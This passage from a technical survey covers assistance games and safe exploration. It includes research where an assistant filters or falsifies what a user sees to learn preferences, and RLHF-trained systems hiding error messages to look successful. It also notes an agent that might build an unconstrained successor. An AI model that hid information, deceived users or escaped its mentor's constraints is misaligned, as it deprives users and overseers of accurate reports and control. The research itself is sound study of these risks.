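Emmons and colleagues study this possibility, which they call observation interference. An action interferes with observations if the assistant could have taken another action that had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gave the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another, in Blackwell's sense, if the other is a noisier version of it. They avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities, even though interference leaves that person less certain.

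One reason to interfere is to pass on private information. Suppose a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a software package for graphics processors. Some versions won't work with the user's other software, and only the assistant knows which. The assistant can't send a message, but it can remove entries from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions, so the user knows that any version still on the list will work.

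The assistant may also interfere with what the human sees to learn what the human wants. Suppose a user is choosing between two computers for a job. The user cares a lot about whether a computer is built around a graphics processor (GPU) or an ordinary processor (CPU), and a little about whether a CPU is made by Intel or AMD. Both available machines are CPU machines, so the user's choice would reveal only the minor preference. The assistant can make one of them look like a GPU machine and see which the user picks. It can then use what it learns when it later has to choose between a GPU and a CPU machine for the user.

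In this example, a good choice is worth 1 now and 10 later. If each preference is equally likely, an honest display yields 1 now and 5 later on average. The false display makes the user choose blindly between Intel and AMD, which yields 0.5 on average now, but the assistant then knows enough to get the full 10 later. Asking the user would be better if the assistant had only one decision to make, but Emmons and colleagues have in mind an assistant with so many decisions that asking about each would be a burden.

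Finally, an assistant may hide information from someone who makes mistakes. For example, a user has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. The user makes mistakes according to the same formula as the human in the off-switch game (with $\beta = 1$), so mistakes are most likely when the settings seem close in value.

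| What the user reads | Apparent difference in value | Chance of a mistake | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 or 7 | 27% or 0.1% | 3.86 |
| Summary | 4 | 1.8% | 3.93 |

The user learns from the manual when the choice hardly matters, and then makes many more mistakes. With the summary, every choice looks fairly important. Emmons and colleagues also say that people are more likely to misread a long manual, but the formula doesn't include length. The example therefore assumes that people's mistakes depend only on how much seems to be at stake. Even under that assumption, the full manual is better for a user who chooses almost at random.

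### Interference and the value of information

The CUDA example appears to contradict the theorem that free information never hurts, since the user does better with a shorter list. Emmons and colleagues resolve this by comparing whole policies instead of single actions. A policy of always removing versions 3 and 7 would only destroy information, but a policy of removing exactly the incompatible versions adds information for a user who knows the policy, because every remaining version must be compatible. The user couldn't produce the filtered list by adding noise to the full one, because the full list doesn't show which versions are compatible.

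They prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't interfere in this broader sense. The argument is similar to the one for a single agent. If an optimal policy did interfere, the assistant could switch to the more informative policy, and the human could add the missing noise mentally and behave as before, so the payoff would be the same. In principle, the assistant might keep switching to more informative policies forever, so they choose the optimal policy that leaves the human least uncertain on average.

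The theorem requires the human to play their part perfectly. For the two CPU machines, a non-interfering solution exists, but it requires the user to pick the first machine to mean "I prefer GPUs" and the second to mean "I prefer CPUs", regardless of which machine they like. Few people would do this without being told. If people simply choose the machine they like best, the assistant's best response interferes even when judged by its whole policy. It also interferes with the user who reads the summary, because that user can't choose to stop making mistakes.

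Communication removes some of these incentives. If the assistant can send the user any message, it can show the full CUDA list and say which versions work. In the two-machine case, the user must also be able to tell the assistant what they prefer. Emmons and colleagues prove that with unlimited communication in both directions, some optimal solution involves no interference, and the human can take observations at face value and choose whatever they like best. They caution that messages take time to read and that people and assistants sometimes misunderstand each other.

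### How much should an assistant hide?

Hiding things to communicate also destroys information that only the human has. Emmons and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulated shopping game with five products. A product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The human sees the first number for every product, and the assistant sees the second for some. The assistant can hide products but can't send messages. The human then chooses from the products that remain. The researchers simulated 30,000 games for each setting, varying how many products the assistant hid, how many it had information about, and how reliably the human chose.

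When the assistant had no private information, each hidden product lowered the payoff. Hiding products became more useful as the assistant knew more. If the human chose almost at random and the assistant had information about two products, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, in effect making the choice itself. This raised the average payoff from about 1 to about 1.21. When the human chose more reliably, hiding too many products wasted the human's knowledge.

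The trade-off is easy to calculate for a human who always picks the best product they can see and an assistant that knows the second number for all five:

| Products hidden | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.38 |
| 2 or 3 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.33 |

If the two could pool their information, they would get about 1.48. Hiding the right number of products achieves a little over half of that improvement.

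### Feedback from people who see only part of the outcome

In all of these games, the assistant maximizes what the human gets. RLHF instead trains a system on what people think of its work, and they may not see everything it did. Lang and colleagues analyzed this case in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) and, as Emmons and colleagues summarize it, proved that partial observability creates two risks. One is deceptive inflation, in which a system makes its work look better than it is. The other is overjustification, in which it sacrifices some of the quality of its work to make a better impression.

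Lang and colleagues give the example of a system that installs software and can either show or hide error messages. Suppose the installation fails half the time. An evaluator who takes a log without errors as a sign of success will approve every attempt when errors are hidden, but only half when they are shown. Training will then favor hiding errors, although the software works equally often either way. An evaluator who knew that the system hid errors would put the chance of success at only 50% after seeing a clean log, and the system would gain nothing on average by hiding them.

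In a similar assistance game, Emmons and colleagues found the opposite behavior. An assistant installs some software, which works half the time, on a machine where logging is off. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, the user shouldn't run it, and the payoff is 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, the user can run the experiment only when the installation worked, and the average payoff is 0.5. The optimal assistant therefore turns logging on, which reveals its own failures. The assistant has no private information in this game, and Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant without private information never needs to interfere if the human plays optimally.

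Experiments published later in 2024 support the concern about RLHF. Emmons and colleagues cite two papers as evidence that training on human feedback teaches language models to mislead people: *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen and colleagues, and *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, by Williams and colleagues. *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, a Berkeley dissertation, covers these failures along with observation interference and the off-switch problem.

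### Repeated play and imperfect players

In these models, an assistant runs code without asking, or shortens a list, because the human ends up better off. The results aren't examples of harm, but they show that an assistant that shares a person's goal won't necessarily defer or be open. Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff might leave out something people care about. For example, if a user values having the final say and the payoff doesn't include this, the gain from 1 to 7/4 may not be an improvement.

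The optimal solutions also assume that each player knows the other's policy. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues present learning algorithms for repeated play that don't need this assumption. But only the human has private information in their model, so the algorithms don't cover an assistant that has seen something the human hasn't.

The off-switch results come from a single round, so the human cannot learn what the assistant's questions mean. Tong analyzes what changes over many rounds. The warehouse operator may learn from accidents, since each retrieval from the unsafe shelf has a 90% chance of an outcome that never happens with a sound shelf. The robot can also start asking before the operator takes its questions seriously. The first question lowers the payoff by 100 and changes nothing that day, but if the operator knows that the robot asks only about unsafe shelves, they will act on the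 next question. With a discount factor of 0.9, this policy is better than never asking if the chance that the operator would want to stop the robot is above about 13%. The threshold is 12% when the operator responds at once. Tong leaves open how the robot should best combine asking with letting the operator learn from accidents.

Garber and colleagues don't know how often situations like their examples occur in practice. Emmons and colleagues raise the concern that real assistants may hide information for a mixture of good and bad reasons. They suggest that future systems could disclose when they have hidden something and let users override that choice. In the CUDA example, a note that the list was filtered and a button to show the rest would let the user check the assistant's judgment.

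## What changes when the hidden fact is how the world works?

An agent can know exactly what people want and still not know what its actions will do. It then learns much of this by trying things, and some trials may do permanent damage.

### Learning as part of the plan

In a Bayes-adaptive MDP, the agent can plan without knowing the transition probabilities $P(s,a,s')$ by treating its history $h$ (everything it has done and seen) as part of the state. If it takes action $a$ in state $s$, the probability that it will next see $s'$ is

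$$\Pr(s' \mid s,h,a) = \int P(s,a,s')\, \Pr(P \mid h)\, dP$$

This averages over all the transition probabilities the agent considers possible, weighted by its current belief. The agent then adds $a$ and $s'$ to the history. As *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* explains, nothing about this larger problem is unknown, so the agent can in principle solve it like any other MDP. The solution is the best the agent can do given its prior, and it includes the right amount of exploration.

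Suppose a delivery robot can take the main road, which is worth 6 a day, or a shorter road over a drawbridge, which is worth 10 if the bridge is down and 0 if it is up. The bridge has the same chance of being down every day, but the robot doesn't know that chance and starts by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the bridge was down on $d$ of the robot's $k$ visits, the robot estimates the chance that it will be down on the next visit as $(d+1)/(k+2)$.

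| Days left | Main road every day | Try the bridge, then do whatever looks best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 12 | 11.33 |
| 3 | 18 | 17.83 |
| 4 | 24 | 24.33 |

The robot should try the bridge only if it has at least four days left. With four days, trying the bridge loses 1 on average on the first day. Half the time the robot finds the bridge usable, which raises the expected value of the other three days from 18 to 20.67. Otherwise, it goes back to the main road and loses nothing more. The information is therefore worth 1.33 on average, which is more than the 1 lost to get it.

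*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) splits the value of every situation in this way. The value of opportunity is what the agent could expect with its original beliefs (here 18), and the value of information is what its knowledge adds (2.67 if the bridge was down). Common reinforcement learning algorithms don't account for the value of information, so designers often add a bonus for novelty, much like the control engineers' bonus for probing. *VariBAD* (2019) explains that a Bayes-adaptive planner doesn't need such a bonus.

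### Traps

The robot can risk trying the bridge because it loses only one day's reward if the trip is wasted. A trap is a state from which the agent cannot return and after which its reward is permanently lower. Traps undermine most of the guarantees theorists have proved about learning.

These guarantees usually concern regret, which is how much less reward the agent gets than the best policy would. If regret is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average loss per step shrinks toward zero. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example of two possible worlds in which no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in both. In one world, action $a$ earns 1 each time, but taking action $b$ even once makes the reward 0 forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. The agent has to choose its first action before it has any evidence about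 which world it is in, so any rule has at least a 50% chance of choosing the harmful action in one of the two worlds.

Theorists often avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, or that someone regularly resets it to the start. Others judge the agent only by how well it does from its current state. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that by that standard an agent in a trap counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there.

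They also prove that this kind of optimality is dangerous to aim for. If an agent is certain to approach it in every computable environment, then for any event, the agent will eventually either cause it or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. The agent has to keep trying everything because any untested sequence of actions might lead to something better. The proof assumes that the environment doesn't offer near-maximal rewards forever, because an agent that recognized such an environment could stop exploring.

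A Bayes-adaptive agent avoids this outcome because it weighs possible worlds by its prior instead of trying to succeed in all of them. As a result, it may never find the best policy if it believes exploring is too dangerous.

### Being able to return

Early work on safe exploration required that the agent be able to return to where it started. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, compare this to a beginner learning to fly a model helicopter, who stays low enough to land safely at any moment. They call an exploration policy $\delta$-safe if an agent recalled at a random time has a return policy that gets it home with probability at least $\delta$. The agent then chooses the most useful of the safe exploration policies.

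The return policy has to work using only what the agent knows. Suppose a robot can enter a valley whose only exit is on the left in one possible world and on the right in another. A way back exists in both worlds, but a robot that can't tell them apart may not find it. Averaging the possible worlds into one model doesn't solve the problem. For example, a door might either always open or never open, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each attempt has a 50% chance of opening the door, so a robot that kept trying would be sure to get out eventually. In reality, the robot has a 50% chance of being locked in, however many times it tries.

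Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. They therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check. Every policy that meets it is safe, but the condition may rule out some useful exploration. Their method worked on grids of up to 50 by 100 squares and explored better than standard methods in their experiments, which included a simulation of Martian terrain.

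The agent also has to learn about places before it visits them. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) does this for a simulated Mars rover, using a statistical model that treats nearby ground as similar. The rover explored the flat area around a crater without entering it. A version that checked whether the next spot was safe, but not whether the rover could get back from it, soon got stuck with no safe path to its next target.

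### A one-way choice

Sometimes the agent can't get any evidence about a routine without trying it. Suppose a safe routine earns 1 per step, which at a discount factor of 0.99 is worth $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ in total. An untried routine earns either 2 per step, worth 200, or nothing, and the agent can't go back once it switches. If the untried routine earns nothing with probability $p$, trying it is worth $200(1-p)$, so an agent that maximizes expected reward tries it whenever $p$ is below one half. At $p = 0.3$, trying it is worth 140, so the agent switches despite a 30% chance of earning nothing from then on.

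Now suppose the agent can ask a mentor who knows whether the untried routine is good. The agent switches if it is and keeps its current routine otherwise. At $p = 0.3$, this plan has an expected value of $0.7 \cdot 200 + 0.3 \cdot 100 = 170$, minus any reward lost by asking. The agent should ask if that loss is below 30.

| Chance of a trap | Try it | Stay with the safe routine | Ask (before the cost) | Highest cost worth paying |
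|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 198 | 100 | 199 | 1 |
| 10% | 180 | 100 | 190 | 10 |
| 30% | 140 | 100 | 170 | 30 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 150 | 50 |
| 80% | 40 | 100 | 120 | 20 |

The mentor is most useful when the agent is indifferent between trying and staying. If asking carries no penalty but the answer is slow, an agent with $p = 0.3$ should keep to the safe routine and wait up to 55 steps for the answer. If the mentor gives the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$, following the advice is worth $170 - 100\varepsilon$, which is more than trying without advice if the mentor is wrong less than 30% of the time.

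This calculation depends on the agent's estimate of $p$. The main theorems about asking for help are meant to guarantee good behavior under weaker assumptions about what the agent knows.

### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy's agent can delegate any step to an advisor, who then acts in its place while it watches. Kosoy calls an advisor "sane" if it never enters a trap and always has at least some minimum chance of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. In the two-world example, the agent can delegate its first step and learn which action is safe by watching which one the advisor takes.

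The general algorithm starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the world and the advisor. At regular intervals, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its beliefs, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks the other hypotheses it still considers possible. If the advisor would never take that action under one of them, the action might lead into a trap, so the agent delegates to the advisor. The agent discards any hypothesis whose probability falls very low, since otherwise it might never stop delegating.

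Kosoy proves that, with the right settings, regret grows at most in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{-3/4}$, and the number of delegations grows at most roughly in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. The effective planning horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so making it 10,000 times longer raises the bound on regret 1,000-fold but the bound on delegations only about 10-fold.

The agent can become much better than its advisor. In a problem with no traps, even an advisor who acts at random counts as sane, and the agent still learns to act almost optimally. But the true hypothesis has to be on the agent's list of hypotheses, and the world must have finitely many states. The bounds also grow quickly as the list gets longer.

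### Pessimism about the unprecedented

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows the agent to consider infinitely many models of the world, with no limit on how the future may depend on the past. The agent selects models from most to least probable until they account for more than a fraction $\beta$ of its belief. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. In the one-way choice, an agent with $\beta = 0.95$ would try the new routine only if the chance of a trap was below 5%, instead of below 50%.

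A pessimistic agent explores very little, so it learns new strategies from a mentor. At each step, it draws one model of the world and one of the mentor at random from its beliefs. If the mentor would do much better under these models than the agent's own pessimistic estimate, the agent is likely to let the mentor act. It also lets the mentor act whenever its pessimistic estimate is zero for every policy. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls toward zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor chooses between two actions by flipping a coin, and the action for heads earns twice as much as the one for tails, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

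Their main safety result concerns any event $E$ that has never happened. Take the true model of the world, $\mu$, and make a copy that is identical except that all rewards are zero forever once $E$ happens. Until then, both models predict the same observations, so no evidence can count against the copy in particular. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep the copy among the models it considers, every policy that causes $E$ immediately has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will do something else or ask the mentor. The probability that it never causes $E$ before the mentor does is at least

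$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true model and $c_E$ is how probable the copy is compared with the original.

The designers don't need to describe $E$, or even think of it, for this to work. But the agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If the true model starts with a probability of one half and the copy is a thousand times less probable, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta$ to be at least 0.999995. The theorem also assumes that the agent's models include the true one, that actual rewards stay above some positive minimum, and that a computer could recognize $E$ within set limits on time and memory. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent is intractable except with very simple sets of models.

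### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets a similar result from an agent that maximizes expected reward in the usual way. Actual rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent believes that trying anything new could improve its rewards only slightly but could also bring a reward of $-L$.

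A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls to $-1$ or below. If the agent assigns probability $q$ to receiving $-L$ forever, its predicted value is at most $1 - (L+1)q$. With $L = 999$, a 0.2% chance is enough to trigger the handover. The agent's prior covers every computable environment and favors those with short descriptions. In some of these environments, rewards collapse the first time a particular event happens, and the prior gives this possibility more weight when the event is simpler to describe. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if $L$ is large enough for a given event, the agent never causes that event before a mentor does. Each extra bit needed to describe the event doubles the required $L$.

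Mentors also take over at random times, but less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them. This makes the agent competitive with its best mentor on all but a shrinking fraction of steps. The result is stronger than Cohen and Hutter's because they didn't show how quickly the agent would catch up. Catching up can still take a long time. With the theorem's schedule and a discount factor of 0.99, after a million steps mentors would control about 70% of the steps, and after a billion about a quarter.

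Ebtekar and Cohen describe several limitations of the agent. No computer can run it exactly, so any real version would be an approximation. The agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may avoid a simple but unprecedented success as well as a disaster. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

### How much help does an agent need?

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses no prior. In each round, the agent sees a situation $x$ and either acts or asks a mentor. Its payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of its payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round. The agent never sees these payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

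What it has instead is an assumption called local generalization. If $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$ and $\mu$ is the payoff, then

$$\big|\mu(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

In other words, an action that the mentor chose in a similar situation is almost as safe as the one the mentor would choose now. ($L$ here measures how quickly this stops being true as situations become less alike.)

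Still, in the general case, if the agent asks in a shrinking fraction of rounds, its chance of avoiding catastrophe can fall toward zero, even with a mentor who never causes one. The proof divides the situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer in one.

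Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and $L = 1$. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, so the agent has to guess in them and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the agent makes about 450,000 of them. Its chance of getting through all million rounds without a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

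Much better results are possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The counterexample needs a mentor who might follow any pattern across the sections. For learnable classes, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that sometimes asks the mentor what to do. As the number of rounds grows, its total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's and the fraction of rounds in which it asks both go to zero. The algorithm gives more weight to candidate policies that have matched the mentor's past answers, and uses the weights to choose an action. It then finds the most similar situation in which the mentor took that action when asked. If that situation is too different from the present one, it asks the mentor.

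In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result on avoiding catastrophe to MDPs with traps and infinitely many states, where the agent also has to earn reward. They show that both regret and the number of questions the agent asks grow more slowly than the number of steps, $T$. To their knowledge, this is the first such guarantee for problems of this kind. A single irreversible mistake can lose the reward for all $T$ steps, but if the total probability of such mistakes shrinks as $T$ grows, the expected loss, which is at most about $T$ times that probability, still grows more slowly than $T$.

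The limits on regret and on questions both grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constant factors, this gives the following for a million steps:

| Dimensions | Questions | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% |
| 100 | 934,000 | 93% |

With ten dimensions, the share would fall to 10% only after $10^{22}$ steps, because the agent has to ask about examples from every part of a space that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of existing data could reduce this burden considerably. They say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

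### What the mentor has to be like

These theorems mostly guarantee that the agent will be about as safe as its mentor. If the mentor has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, it has only a 37% chance of getting through a million rounds without one, and an agent that does equally well has zero regret. Plaut and colleagues (2024) write that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if no mentor for it is almost always safe.

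In one respect, the mentor's job is easier than that of a supervisor who approves or blocks an agent's actions, because the mentor only has to know one safe thing to do. The supervisor has to recognize every dangerous action, including strategies that no person would have thought of. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may fail to recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves.

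But the mentor has to know a safe action in any situation the agent reaches. Kosoy's advisor must avoid traps in every state, including states the advisor would never have entered alone. Ebtekar and Cohen raise the same concern about mentors who take over after someone else has been acting. The mentor must also be available immediately, because the theorems let the agent defer to the mentor at any step. The theorems limit how often the agent asks, but they don't account for whether each question is worth asking, as the one-way choice does.

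### What counts as similar

Kosoy's agent doesn't need to judge similarity, because it has only finitely many states and hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues think that a real agent will probably never see exactly the same state twice, so it has to rely on similar ones. In a medical scan, a 3.1 mm spot is usually about as dangerous as a 3 mm spot. But if the risk jumps between those two sizes, judging similarity by the difference in size breaks the assumption that similar states carry similar risks. A better description would have to treat the two spots as very different.

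Their agent needs to know exactly how far each new situation is from the relevant earlier ones, though it doesn't need to know the right description. That is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build. If the agent mistakes an unfamiliar situation for a familiar one, it acts without asking when it needs help. The pessimistic agents rely on their priors instead of measuring distance. Those priors give little weight to an event that takes a long description, so protecting against it requires more pessimism.

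An agent that can abstain can use familiarity as a partial substitute for a mentor. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studies an agent that either acts or abstains in each round. If it always acts in the first round, whatever the situation, its expected regret can be infinite. If situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, an agent that is more careful in unfamiliar ones can achieve sublinear regret. But if every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to learn when acting is worthwhile.

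## Is maximising expected reward cautious enough?

A standard POMDP agent is risk-neutral, so it values a guaranteed reward of 100 the same as an even chance of 0 or 200. Any caution it shows comes from the payoffs and the prior, and the same agent would be reckless with some other payoffs and priors.

In the one-way choice, at a 30% chance of a trap, trying the new routine was worth 140 and staying was worth 100. A designer might consider that chance of permanent ruin far too high and cap it at 1%. If the agent can't ask a mentor, it has to stay, and the cap costs 40 units of expected reward. (An agent that may randomize could try the new routine one time in 30, which keeps the chance of ruin at 1% and recovers 1.3 of the 40.)

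*Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of methods for building in such a preference. Some keep expected reward as the objective and add limits on separate costs, while others replace expected reward with a different objective.

### Limits on average cost

A constrained POMDP gives each action a cost as well as a reward, and sets a budget $\hat c$ for the total:

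$$\max_\pi V_R^\pi(b_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_C^\pi(b_0) \le \hat c$$

Here $V_R^\pi(b_0)$ and $V_C^\pi(b_0)$ are the expected discounted reward and cost of policy $\pi$ from the starting belief. The cost could be wheel damage, energy or time spent near people.

Because the budget applies only at the start, an agent can keep to its plan even when new information pushes the expected damage over budget. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover choosing between two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and rocks do damage worth 10. The budget is 5. A sensor that is right 80% of the time reports rocks in tunnel A, which raises the expected damage there to 8. The rover still goes in, because the plan as a whole is within budget. If the sensor had reported no rocks,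 the expected damage would have been 2, and the two cases average 5.

Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". It also makes the agent inconsistent over time. If the rover replanned after the bad reading, with the same budget, it would avoid tunnel A. But replanning doesn't solve the problem. In a simplified version, entering tunnel A regardless of the sensor reading earns 12 on average, and choosing tunnel B from the beginning earns 10. A planner that started toward A and replanned at every step earned only 6.12.

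Their remedy is to apply the budget at every belief the agent can reach. The agent keeps track of what is left, starting from $d_0 = \hat c$ and updating after each action:

$$d_{t+1} = \frac{d_t - C(b_t,a_t)}{\gamma}$$

The expected future cost must never exceed $d_t$, so a low expected cost after a lucky reading can no longer offset a high one after an unlucky reading. The best plan is then consistent over time and doesn't need random choices. Ho and colleagues compared their planner with a standard one for constrained POMDPs. In the table, a trial is over budget if the expected cost of the actions taken exceeded the limit.

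| Problem | Standard: trials over budget | Standard: reward | Recursive: trials over budget | Recursive: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 51% | 12.00 | 0% | 10.00 |
| Larger cave | 50% | 1.61 | 0% | 1.03 |
| Tiger problem with a cost limit | 75% | −1.69 | 0% | −5.75 |
| Rock sampling, medium | 41% | 11.98 | 0% | 11.77 |
| Rock sampling, large | 36% | 10.78 | 0% | 6.61 |

Consistency reduces the reward by anywhere from almost nothing to well over a third. Some of the loss in the large problem may come from the planner, which scales less well than the standard one.

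*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) studies a similar rule for agents that see the state. Each state has its own limit on future cost, regardless of the cost so far, so an agent may need to remember how it reached its current state. Suppose two starting points lead to the same room, where a risky action earns 1 and costs 1, but only one starting point permits any future cost. An agent that looks only at its current state must never take the action, while one that remembers its starting point can take it half the time. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even a nearly optimal policy without memory is NP-hard. With memory, an algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time if the policy may exceed the limits very slightly.

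### Limits on the chance of failure

A budget for average cost is itself risk-neutral about cost. It treats certain damage of 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10 as equally acceptable. A chance constraint limits the probability of going over budget instead. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) writes it as

$$\Pr\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t) \le d\Big) \ge 1-\delta$$

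where $d$ is the budget and $\delta$ is the probability of exceeding it that the designer will accept.

If $d$ is 5, $\delta$ is 1% and the limit applies to the rover's belief when it enters a tunnel, the rover must be at least 99% sure that the tunnel has no rocks. If it could take repeated independent readings, it would need four more "clear" readings than "rocky" ones, since each "clear" reading multiplies the odds that the tunnel is clear by four. The constraint makes the rover gather information even though no reward depends on it.

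But if the limit applies only at the start, the loophole in the cave example remains. Zhitnikov and Indelman's *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) instead checks the beliefs throughout the planner's search tree, which branches over possible actions and observations. It deletes any action that breaks the limit and removes that action's effect on the values higher up the tree, which would otherwise partly reflect actions the robot will never take.

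Designers also have to choose $\delta$, but they may find that easier than choosing a penalty. *ConstrainedZero* (2024) lets them set a target level of safety instead of tuning the reward. A neural network estimates the probability of failure from each belief, and the planner adjusts the target as it searches. According to the paper, actual safety may still differ from the target when planning is approximate.

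Neither kind of limit gives the agent a reason to prefer a safer plan once the limit is met. A chance constraint also does not account for the size of a failure. If failure means damage above 5, damage of 6 counts the same as damage of 6,000.

### Weighing the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does take size into account. It is the average cost in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases:

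$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min_w \Big\{ w + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, E[\max(X-w,\,0)] \Big\}$$

The best $w$ is the cost at which the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes begins. At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the average cost, and lowering $\alpha$ makes the agent more averse to risk.

In the one-way choice, an agent that considers only the worst 10% of its outcomes tries the new routine if the chance of a trap is below 5%, whereas an agent that maximises expected reward tries it if the chance is below 50%. At exactly 5%, half of those worst outcomes are traps worth 0 and half are successes worth 200, so they average 100, the same as staying.

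In a longer problem, the designer has to decide which uncertainty to be pessimistic about. Applying CVaR to the total cost of the whole run is the most direct choice, but it is hard to compute because the planner has to track the distribution of totals. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, apply it one step at a time, to the value of the next belief:

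$$V(b) = \min_a \Big\{ c(b,a) + \gamma\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[V(b')\big] \Big\}$$

The step-by-step version works backwards like ordinary value iteration, but its pessimism compounds. Suppose each of two steps has an independent 10% chance of a loss of 100. The average total loss is 20, and the worst 10% of totals average 110. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the step-by-step version gives 200, as if both losses were certain, although they occur together only 1% of the time.

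Pariente and Indelman tested the method with two planners on two tasks, running 200 episodes for each combination. The method lowered the step-by-step risk measure by 17% to 51%. Their planners were designed to minimize this measure, so the result shows that the planning works but doesn't show that the measure defines risk in the right way.

Their later paper, *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026), applies pessimism only to uncertainty about the agent's current state. It replaces an action's average cost under the current belief with the CVaR of that cost, and averages over the future as usual. Any ordinary planner can use the new cost without other changes. However, if the agent sees the result of a gamble before incurring its cost, the method counts only the gamble's average cost. The paper acknowledges that the method doesn't directly control the worst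 total costs.

Pariente and Indelman compared this version with ordinary planners on four tasks, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and 500 episodes per setting. One task was a chase with danger zones that gave a reward of +10 with probability 0.9 and −90 with probability 0.1. The average reward is zero, so a risk-neutral planner gains nothing on average by avoiding the zones. One ordinary planner spent about four steps per episode in them and its risk-averse version spent 0.04, and both always reached the goal.

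The results were less good for pushing an object past an obstacle. Collisions fell from 2.83 to 1.78 per episode with the first planner and from 2.79 to 1.66 with the second, but the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal also fell, from 68% to 27% and from 64% to 33%. Pariente and Indelman attribute this to the chosen $\alpha$ and say that a larger one would trade some safety for success. The choice of risk measure also matters. With the second planner, the step-by-step version had 2.18 collisions per episode and reached the goal 71% of the time, so it was safer than the ordinary version and no less successful. With the first planner, it had more collisions than the ordinary version and reached the goal less often.

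A planner can also use CVaR as a constraint. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) maximizes average reward while keeping the CVaR of the cost below a threshold, and updates the remaining budget as costs build up.

### Planning for the worst model

The methods so far take the probabilities as given. A robust POMDP allows for a set $\mathcal M$ of possible models and chooses the policy whose expected reward is highest under the worst of them:

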